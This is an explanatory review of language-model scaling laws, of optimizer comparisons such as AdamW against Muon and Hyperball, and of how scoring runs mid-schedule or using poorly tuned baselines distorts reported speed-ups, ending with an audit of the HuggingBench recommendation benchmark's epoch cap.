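The last layer of a language model turns its internal calculations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and operations, which lowers the counts proportionally far more for small models than for large ones. In Porian's set, the smallest model shrinks from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million without the last layer, and the largest only from 902 million to 826 million. As a result, the best model size appears to grow faster with the compute budget than it really does.

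The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets the best run was about that long or shorter, so the small models were still warming up when Kaplan's method compared them. They needed extra tokens to finish warming up, which made long training look better at small budgets than it should have. Porian and colleagues corrected this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

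Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the decay to each run. Doing so lowered the loss, including at larger budgets, but moved the exponent by only 0.03. On a second dataset the exponent fell from 0.603 to 0.574, with overlapping margins of error.

No budget in the experiment was large enough to make training on more than 10 billion tokens worthwhile. By that point, a cosine schedule planned for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Kaplan's method therefore took losses from short and long runs alike at almost the full learning rate. All the losses were too high, but this did little to change which model size looked best at each budget. Hoffmann's argument depends on the error shrinking as runs get longer, which it did not do over this range.

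The remaining gap came from the optimizer settings. Every run used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and β₂ (another optimizer setting) for each model size gave an exponent of 0.497 without learning rate decay.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the "learning rate schedule", and they were partly right if they meant to include the warm-up. Porian and colleagues think they meant the decay, because Hoffmann's own test varied only the decay. Porian's experiments stopped at 901 million parameters, far below Hoffmann's largest models, and the errors Porian and colleagues identified probably matter less as models grow.

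### How much did the counting matter?

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula for the loss to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they also excluded the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. The formula describes finished runs, so the simulated curves contained no mid-run error, but the exponents were still close to Kaplan's 0.73.

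They also trained real but tiny models, with at most 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. Using six matched schedules per model instead of one raised the all-parameter exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas under Hoffmann's explanation it should have fallen.

Porian and colleagues attribute less of the disagreement to counting, which accounts for only 0.13 of the 0.34 difference in their table. They note that Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem and so reproduced Kaplan's adjusted exponent but not the original 0.88. Both teams still find that unmatched decay contributed little to the disagreement.

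The advice has held up better than the explanation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts and got a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Shifting every model's parameter count by a fixed amount did change how the ratio varied with the budget, which fits Pearce and Song's point about embeddings.

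### How much loss comes from limited training?

Hoffmann's formula for the loss at the end of a run is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The last term falls towards zero as D grows, so E + A/N^α is the asymptote for a model of size N.

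Hoffmann's original constants were wrong because the program that fitted them stopped before convergence. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which triggered its stopping rule too early. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original ones implied about 70.

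The early stop also made the result look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting on random samples of their data, but each fit stopped close to where it started. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

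A/N^α = 482.01 / (2.8 × 10^11)^0.3478 ≈ 0.050

B/D^β = 2085.43 / (3 × 10^11)^0.3658 ≈ 0.132

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.000.

The next table compares this with Chinchilla and with the split that Kaplan's formulas give for a similar budget.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's split | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.035 | 0.185 | 2.037 |
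| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Limited training accounts for about 7% of the total loss at Gopher's size, but 72% of the reducible loss, the part above E. With unlimited fresh text, the loss would fall by 0.132, from 2.000 to 1.868, and the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token would rise by about 14%. Doubling the tokens to 600 billion would remove 0.030 of that 0.132, slightly more than Chinchilla's advantage of 0.026, but would take twice the compute.

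For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because moving a little compute between model size and training data then barely changes the loss. For Chinchilla, both terms are 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so a slightly smaller model trained on slightly more tokens would have done better. Further training could still lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.075, so even a compute-optimal model is far from convergence.

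The total loss is more certain than how it splits into parts. With Hoffmann's original constants, the total for Gopher's size is 1.967, only 0.03 lower, but the part due to limited training is 0.221 instead of 0.132. Both sets of constants come from models of at most 16 billion parameters, so all three rows are extrapolations.

### Predicting the loss under another schedule

Hoffmann's formula has no term for the learning rate, so it cannot give the loss of a run that stops in the middle of its schedule. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, proposed a formula that can:

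L(t) = L₀ + A/S(t)^α − LD(t).

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates at all steps up to t, including the warm-up. Luo and colleagues found that two runs with the same sum have similar losses, even if their schedules differ. LD(t) is the additional drop in loss from lowering the learning rate. As a first approximation, it is proportional to how far the rate has fallen from its peak. In the full version, each cut in the rate takes effect gradually over the following steps.

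Luo and colleagues fitted the formula's seven constants to three runs or fewer and then accurately predicted entire loss curves for other schedules. They also used it to find a schedule that beat the cosine schedule on a model of 400 million parameters. A researcher can use such a formula to estimate how much a truncated run would have gained from the decay it missed. The formula covers one model size at a time and assumes that the model sees new text at every step.

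*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) develops a theory of the same effect for a simpler kind of model. In this theory, the noise from each update grows with the square of the learning rate, and the avoidable part of the loss falls strictly faster with a decaying schedule. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) restates the theory's scaling law using an adjusted learning rate. The new version was fitted to runs that used some methods of controlling the size of the weights, and it also predicted the loss in runs that used another method. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) extends the theory to schedules that also change the batch size.

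Predicting losses across schedules could save a lot of compute. Matching a cosine schedule to every budget roughly doubled the compute used in Porian's experiments, compared with one run per model size. The LLM-jp-4 developers' constant-rate method also avoids this extra compute, but *Survey of Optimizers* cautions that the best peak rate may still depend on how long researchers intend to train.

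### Revising the formula

Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and training, so extra tokens reduce the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is not so in a set of 404 training runs, where increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

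L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. The new version reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the largest runs in their own data, which they had kept out of the fit. It made little difference on the largest runs in the other dataset (2.5% against 2.3%).

The old formula is least accurate for models trained on very few or very many tokens for their size, and Gopher was trained on only about one token per parameter. A 1% error in its predicted loss would be 0.02, almost as large as the calculated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. If k is not 1, the loss from limited training also depends on the size of the model, so the division in the worked example is only approximate.

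Other work has found errors in both the formula and the way researchers fit it. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a neural network to correct the formula's predictions using the full settings of a run. At the largest size tested, about 1.1 billion parameters, the network's predictions tended to be too high, partly because the formula's predictions were too high. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the parabola method, including one that arises when the model sizes tested are not centred on the best size.

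*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) covers models that see the same data more than once. Bryant and Liu distinguish the number of different examples, D, from the total number the model sees, T, which counts repeats. Their formula has separate terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on budgets or datasets larger than those used to fit it.

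They define the loss as the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint, so more training can never raise it. In their formula, T affects only the term for too little training, while overfitting depends on the size of the model and the number of distinct examples. A model that is too large for its data therefore has a higher asymptote, and training longer on the same examples cannot bring the loss below it.

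## Optimizers and training shortcuts whose gains shrink by the end of training

Measuring losses before the learning rate had decayed barely changed Kaplan's estimate of the best model size, but it can badly distort a comparison between two training methods. Many papers propose methods that train a language model to the same quality in half the time or on half the text. When other researchers finished every run and tuned the older method properly, most of these savings shrank and some disappeared. There have also been a few real improvements that didn't show up in early scores.

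### What an optimizer does

Researchers call the numbers that backpropagation calculates, one for each weight, the gradient. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For nearly a decade the standard choice has been AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, the average gradient, and v, the average of its square. At each step it replaces w with

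w − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

Most weights in a language model belong to large matrices. AdamW handles each weight separately, while matrix-based optimizers use the matrix structure. Muon (2024) keeps a running average of each matrix's gradient and makes the resulting update equally strong in all directions, so that a few directions do not dominate. SOAP rotates the gradient onto better-chosen axes and applies a rule like AdamW's there. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the large models whose developers have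 adopted matrix-based optimizers.

A speed-up compares how much training two methods need to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a new optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 2×. Researchers may count steps or hours instead of tokens, which can change the speed-up because some methods take more time per step.

### Scoring the baseline in the middle of its schedule

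*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) describes how a comparison can show a speed-up where there is none. Suppose a new method takes 25% less time per step than the baseline, and researchers train both for 100,000 steps. The new method finishes after 75 hours and the baseline after 100, with the same final score. The researchers then look up the baseline's score at 75 hours, find that it was lower, and report a speed-up. But at 75 hours the baseline was at step 75,000, and on the usual cosine schedule its learning rate was still 23% of the peak. If the researchers had planned its schedule to end at 75 hours, the baseline might have matched the new method.

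Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in the original papers on four of the six methods they tested. To avoid it, they fixed a time budget in advance, decayed the learning rate over that time, and scored each model only at the end. They measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step on a reference machine, so hardware speed did not affect the result.

The six methods try to save time in different ways. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network, whose steps are faster, and later doubles its depth by copying the layers. Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers during training. Selective backprop and RHO loss look for the most useful training examples. Lion and Sophia are optimizers. Kaddour and colleagues tuned each method and trained it for 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single processor. These are the scores for T5, a model that reads one text and writes another,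 on a test of following written instructions:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |

Layer stacking scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, a speed-up of more than 2× at a 6-hour budget. With 24 hours it scored 0.6 points lower than the baseline, which had gained 5.3 points from the extra 18 hours while layer stacking gained nothing. This reversal is probably real, because the spread over three seeds was at most 0.4 points for either method and every score comes from a finished schedule.

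The results for BERT are less clear. After 24 hours, layer stacking scored 79.4 on the GLUE tasks and the baseline scored 78.3, a difference equal to the baseline's standard deviation of 1.1 points. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, the two scored almost the same, at 58.7 and 58.6.

Selective backprop and RHO loss did not help, and the time they take to choose examples is probably not the only reason. When Kaddour and colleagues ignored that time and gave every method the same number of steps, selective backprop still had a slightly higher validation loss than the baseline (2.23 against 2.21). RHO loss had a slightly lower one (2.19) but did worse on GLUE. The low T5 scores of Lion and Sophia are weaker evidence, because the training recipe came from earlier work with AdamW. Without adjustments, the two optimizers did poorly with that recipe or diverged at high learning rates.

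### Ten optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

By 2025, papers on new optimizers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, first posted in September 2025. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on about 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, or 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio.

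The researchers spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length, and for six more they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the settings from smaller models and tested only the most promising optimizers.

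They calculated speed-ups from final losses alone. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's final loss to the formula

L(D) = β + αD^(−B),

where D is the amount of training data and α, β and B are constants. They then worked out how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The final losses for the largest models were as follows. NAdamW is a small modification of AdamW that anticipates the next gradient.

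| Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | NAdamW | SOAP | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 |
| 2 | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 |
| 4 | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 |
| 8 | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 |

Fitting the formula to the AdamW column, with D as the Chinchilla ratio, gives L(D) ≈ 2.665 + 0.240D^(−0.49). Muon's loss at a ratio of 8 was 2.748. AdamW would need a ratio of about 8.8 to reach the same loss, so Muon's speed-up is 8.8/8, or 1.1×.

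No optimizer that Wen and colleagues tested exceeded a 1.4× speedup over AdamW, and the largest speedups were on the smallest models. The best optimizers reached about 1.3× at 0.3 to 0.5 billion parameters and 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, NAdamW did almost as well as Muon, and the gains no longer appeared on downstream benchmarks. With 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%. Wen and colleagues' extrapolation to 7 billion parameters, with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

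The 1.1× figure is uncertain because the loss curves are so flat by the end of training. In the one case where Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings, the loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find. An error of that size in the gap between Muon and AdamW would put the speed-up anywhere from 1.02× to 1.18×. They also report that SOAP overtakes Muon in very long training, but for a 300-million-parameter model at a ratio of 16, the losses differed by only 0.001 (2.990 and 2.991).

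The gains shrink mainly with model size rather than training length. On models of up to half a billion parameters, the speed-ups from matrix-based optimizers grew with longer training. Muon's advantage fell with training length only at 1.2 billion parameters, from about 1.2× at a Chinchilla ratio of 1 to 1.1× at 8.

### Why loss curves cross during the decay

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate is falling. The river valley used earlier to describe learning-rate schedules helps explain this. The loss in the middle of a run depends on how far the weights have moved along the valley and how high up the walls they are bouncing. Suppose optimizer A's position along the valley gives a loss of 2.80 and bouncing adds 0.10, while optimizer B's position gives 2.84 and bouncing adds 0.04. B looks better, at 2.88 against 2.90.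 Lowering the learning rate then removes most of the bouncing, and A finishes about 0.04 ahead.

Optimizers bounce by different amounts because they set their step sizes differently. Shen and colleagues analysed this in a simplified mathematical model. Muon discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its directions, so its steps do not shrink as the weights approach a solution. It is therefore fast at first but prone to overshooting later unless the learning rate falls. Shen and colleagues also trained a small language model on Shakespeare at a constant learning rate. Muon cut the loss quickly for about 500 steps, then stalled at a fairly high value. Decaying the rate reduced the stalling but made Muon somewhat slower early on.

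Learning rate decay also matters more in longer runs. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) divide training into an early phase, when the weights move away from their random starting values, and a later phase, when gradient noise is the main obstacle. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of that noise by averaging the final weights over more of the past updates. When a model is trained on more tokens per parameter, noise limits progress for a larger share of the run, and a score taken before the decay understates the final result by more.

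Loss curves can cross even when both runs use the same optimizer. Wen and colleagues show that changing only the weight decay can make the loss fall faster early in a run and level off sooner.

### A badly tuned baseline is a different problem

A poorly tuned baseline also makes a new method look fast, and training to the end of the schedule does not correct this. Wen and colleagues took the published GPT-3 settings, which many optimizer papers had copied, and changed only the peak learning rate. This made AdamW up to 2× faster on a model with 100 million parameters. Five of the papers that claimed a 2× speed-up had used a baseline of this kind, so a better learning rate for AdamW could account for the entire speed-up they reported.

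Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made high learning rates unstable, which lowered the best rate for AdamW. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

In an influential comparison, the developers of the Kimi models reported that Muon was 2× as fast as AdamW. According to Wen and colleagues, the comparison had two problems: one set of experiments used a low learning rate for AdamW, and another compared models whose learning rates had not fully decayed. A separate group later measured Muon's speedup over AdamW at 1.1× to 1.2×.

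Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so comparing them at any shared value puts one of them at a disadvantage.

The final learning rate is another setting that can produce a large false speed-up. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW to train a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, lowering the learning rate to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate lowered only to the usual 10% of its peak. Researchers who used the first schedule for a new optimizer and the second for the baseline could report a 2.5× speed-up that came from the schedule alone.

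### A second benchmark with different winners

In a similar study at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models and also found that optimizer rankings depend on the length of training. With 124 million parameters and small batches, six optimizers beat AdamW after 1 billion tokens, but AdamW caught up with most of them in longer runs. With 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW up to a Chinchilla ratio of about 1 and lost to it in longer runs.

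Some of these reversals may come from how the optimizers were tuned. Semenov and colleagues usually chose settings on short runs and reused them for longer ones, which favours optimizers whose best settings change little with run length. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for 16.8 billion tokens and then doubled the training length, the optimizers' ranking stayed the same.

The two studies disagree about which optimizers are best. Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers such as Muon performed best. Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, outperformed Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients, and MARS corrects each gradient to reduce its noise.

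Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average out noise. With large batches there is less noise to remove, and Muon's treatment of whole matrices matters more.

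This fits AdEMAMix, which led at every batch size but was not among the optimizers Wen and colleagues tested. It does not fit MARS, which Semenov and colleagues found did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. MARS was still well ahead of Muon in their 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of 1 million tokens. Tuning seems a better explanation for those runs. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better at a similar size. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embeddings.

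### Gains that last or grow

In June 2026 several of the same researchers published Hyperball, a method whose advantage appears only late in training (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). It works on top of an existing optimizer and replaces weight decay. Hyperball fixes the size of each update relative to the weight matrix, and after each step it rescales every matrix to its original overall size. In many layers of a modern language model, the output depends almost entirely on a matrix's direction, not its overall size. Weight decay indirectly controls how fast that direction changes by limiting how large the weights grow, while Hyperball sets the speed directly.

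Muon with Hyperball starts slightly behind Muon with weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls, so a researcher who compared the two halfway through training would have rejected the better method. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. The gain grew as the Chinchilla ratio rose from 1 to 8.

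Some evidence suggests that Hyperball's advantage would last in much longer runs. Wen, Dang and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model on up to 128 billion tokens, about 1,000 per parameter, and estimated that its loss would approach 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 without it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below that of an AdamW baseline, but the researchers had picked the settings for both runs by hand. In a public speed contest on a small model, Muon took 3,325 steps to reach about the same loss with or without Hyperball, while AdamW took 5,625.

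Other recent results also favour ordinary Muon more than the 2025 benchmark did. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon's lead over AdamW grew from 0.048 at a Chinchilla ratio of 1 (2.895 against 2.943) to 0.064 at a ratio of 8 (2.738 against 2.801). The paper used the same AdamW settings as Wen, Hall and colleagues had used for their 1.2-billion-parameter models.

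Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested Muon at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other had 72 billion and was trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both. At the smaller size, with equal batches, the model trained with Muon scored 82.5 on mathematics against 79.7 for AdamW, and both scored 62.2 on coding. At the larger size, where Muon used batches twice as big, the Muon model scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

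These results do not directly contradict the extrapolation in which Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues used batches of at least 25 million tokens, roughly 25 times those in the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter runs, and they report that AdamW gets worse as batches grow while Muon does not. They also matched the two optimizers' learning rates by a formula instead of tuning each one, and AdamW might have done better with a separately tuned rate. Muon probably gives a larger speed-up in very large training runs than the 1.1× figure suggests, but Khona and colleagues do not calculate it.

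### Counting data or counting time

All these speed-ups are measured in tokens. Muon does extra calculations in every step, so it can save data without saving time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured both data use and training time on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They chose each optimizer's settings from 23 candidates, then trained with those settings on five seeds.

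With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW had the lower validation loss on language, by 3.6% for the smaller model and 0.7% for the larger. Muon processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed because the optimizer's own calculations took more than half of its training time.

The comparison at equal time may be unfair to Muon. Both optimizers followed cosine schedules of 5,000 steps on the language models. When AdamW finished, Muon was less than halfway through, with its learning rate still at about 76% of its peak on the smaller model and 63% on the larger. Kaddour and colleagues describe the same mistake, except that here the new method is the one scored mid-schedule. If Muon's schedule had ended when AdamW's did, the 0.7% difference might well have favored Muon.

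The extra computing time is also much smaller in well-written software. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on one processor and did not extend their timing results to large models. Wen, Hall and colleagues estimate that well-implemented matrix-based optimizers add less than 10% overhead. But an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1× saving in tokens.

### When the better loss gives the worse model

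In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026), Li, Gai and colleagues found a reversal that does not appear in the loss curves. They pre-trained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW and fine-tuned them on four datasets, including one of mathematics questions. Because fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it learned before, they measured the loss on both the new task and the original kind of text, and looked for the best combinations of the two losses that each model could reach.

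Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at the end of pre-training for every amount of data. After short pre-training, the Muon models were also better once fine-tuned. After longer pre-training, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less. On the mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10, half the compute-optimal amount, for the 600-million-parameter model. The result held when the researchers chose the pre-training settings to suit fine-tuning rather than to minimize pre-training loss.

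Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how far a model scores the right next token above the wrong ones. They measure this as the gap between the right token's score and the average wrong score, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. When this ratio is large, fine-tuning can change the scores a lot before a wrong token gets the highest score. The ratio was higher for Muon after short pre-training and higher for AdamW after long pre-training. They also prove a similar trend for a much simpler model after a single training step, using plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

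The crossover point varied across the four fine-tuning datasets, but it came earlier for larger models on all of them. If that trend continues beyond 600 million parameters, the large models now trained with Muon are well past the crossover point.

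## HuggingBench, a recommendation benchmark capped at 100 epochs

The optimizer studies usually changed other things along with the length of training, such as the schedule or the tuning. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) changed only the limit on training length. It reran a set of recommendation methods from the HuggingBench benchmark, originally trained for at most 100 epochs, with a limit of 500. Nearly all the runs that had reached the old limit improved, but few of the comparisons between methods changed.

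### The task and the stopping rule

Hugging Face is a website where people share machine-learning models, datasets and small apps called Spaces, and like the ones they favor. *Benchmarking Recommendation, Classification, and Tracing Based on Hugging Face Knowledge Graph* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced HuggingBench. One of its tasks is to recommend items to users based on their likes. The data contain 1,065,220 likes from 38,624 users for 25,080 items. Chen and colleagues used 60% of each user's likes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

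The recommender ranks the items for each user, and Recall@10 is the share of that user's test likes in the top ten. If a user has five test likes and one of them is in the top ten, the score is 0.2. The benchmark averages this over all users. Chen and colleagues reported a best score of 0.1578.

Chen and colleagues tested eleven methods. Six use only the likes, and two also use data on which users follow each other. The other three add a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who published a model or which model it was fine-tuned from. They released four versions of the graph. The 1-hop graph contains facts directly about the items, and the 2-hop graph extends one step further. The publisher graph records only who published what, and the homogeneous graph contains only links between items.

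Training lasted at most 100 epochs. The program checked the validation score every three epochs and stopped training after five checks (15 epochs) without improvement. A run whose best score came after epoch 85 would therefore reach the cap before early stopping could end it.

### Two budgets scored on one run

Podstawski first reproduced the published scores, almost all to within 0.002, and then trained 29 settings with three seeds each. A setting is a method, combined with a graph if the method uses one. In the long runs, the program recorded the test score of the best checkpoint from the first 100 epochs and then continued training under the same early-stopping rule. The scores for the short and long budgets come from the same run, so a lucky or unlucky start cannot explain the difference between them. This design would have been unfair to the shorter budget with a cosine schedule, because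 epoch 100 would have fallen in the middle of the schedule.

The audit also found an error in the data. The software assumes that an item has the same number in the list of likes and in the knowledge graph. In three of the four released graphs the numbers do not match, so the software attached facts to the wrong items. Podstawski corrected the numbering and trained the graph-based methods on both the original and the corrected data.

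These are the settings that reached the 100-epoch cap with at least one seed. The scores are Recall@10 averaged over the three seeds:

| Method and graph | Seeds that reached the cap | 100 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 3 | 0.1297 | 0.1362 |
| DSL | 3 | 0.1433 | 0.1456 |
| LightGCL | 1 | 0.1401 | 0.1400 |
| KGIN, released 1-hop | 1 | 0.1169 | 0.1171 |
| KGRec, released 1-hop | 3 | 0.0845 | 0.1107 |
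| KGRec, corrected 1-hop | 2 | 0.1457 | 0.1481 |
| KGRec, released 2-hop | 2 | 0.0937 | 0.0969 |
| KGRec, corrected 2-hop | 2 | 0.1479 | 0.1493 |
| KGRec, released publisher | 3 | 0.0943 | 0.1054 |
| KGRec, corrected publisher | 3 | 0.1204 | 0.1379 |

Eight of the 29 settings reached the cap with each of the first two seeds and seven with the third, a total of 23 runs. Of these, 21 improved when training continued, with their best results between epochs 105 and 354. Early stopping ended all of them well before the new cap. LightGCN gained 5% on average, and KGRec on the released 1-hop graph gained 31%.

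The other two runs show that a run can reach the cap without its reported score being too low. One DSL run peaked at epoch 96 and stopped at 111, so the old cap would have ended it after its best epoch but before the stopping rule did. One LightGCL run improved on the validation data after epoch 100 but scored 0.0001 lower on the test data. That loss is negligible, but it is another case where a better validation score did not carry over.

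For LightGCL, the seed mattered far more than the cap. Chen and colleagues reported 0.1558, the best score among the methods that use only likes, and Podstawski got about the same with the same seed. But the average over three seeds was 0.1401, so the other two must have averaged about 0.132. The published score is not a lower bound on what a typical LightGCL run would reach, even with 500 epochs.

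### Why the cap affected only some methods

The methods learn at very different speeds. *LightGCN* (2020), which introduced the method of that name, says 1,000 epochs are typically enough for the method to converge, ten times the HuggingBench cap. The paper also used batches of 1,024 examples on most datasets, compared with 4,096 in HuggingBench, so each epoch contained more updates for the same amount of data.

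Several newer methods add contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same user or item and different ones to different users or items. *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?* (2021), which introduced one of these methods, SimGCL, reports that SimGCL reached its best score after 25, 11 and 10 epochs on three datasets. LightGCN was still hundreds of epochs from convergence when the contrastive methods began to overfit. HuggingBench's cap of 100 epochs therefore did not affect SimGCL's result but stopped LightGCN before it converged.

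### What changed with 500 epochs

Correcting the 1-hop graph raised KGRec's score by 0.0613 with 100 epochs of training, but by only 0.0374 with 500. The model trained on the faulty graph learned more slowly, so it gained 0.0262 from the extra epochs, while the model trained on the corrected graph gained 0.0024. The shorter training run therefore made the data error's effect on the score look more than 60% larger than it was.

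This did not happen on every graph. With the extra epochs, the benefit of the correction grew from 0.0261 to 0.0325 on the publisher graph and barely changed on the 2-hop graph. Knowing only that the runs had been cut short, a reader could not have told whether the estimated harm from the error was too high or too low. The correction still improved KGRec on every graph with every seed under both budgets.

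Early stopping may also have distorted some of these results. When Podstawski fixed KGRec at two layers and used the released 1-hop graph, two runs peaked at epochs 33 and 27 and stopped 15 epochs later. The run with the third seed continued past epoch 100 and gained more from the longer budget than the model with the corrected graph did. The first two runs may have stopped during a temporary dip in the validation score, in which case raising the cap could not help them.

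Training for longer also weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the homogeneous graph gave the best results. For KGRec on the released graphs, the homogeneous graph was best after 100 epochs, averaging 0.0987 while none of the others exceeded 0.0943. After 500 epochs, the 1-hop and publisher graphs had overtaken it, at 0.1107 and 0.1054. But the data error mattered more. Once it was corrected, all three other graphs beat the homogeneous one within the original 100 epochs.

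### What stayed the same

Podstawski compared 36 pairs of settings under both budgets. One pair reversed its order with every seed, 28 kept their order with every seed, and the other seven gave mixed results. Correcting the graphs had a much larger effect, reversing the order of ten of 27 pairs with every seed.

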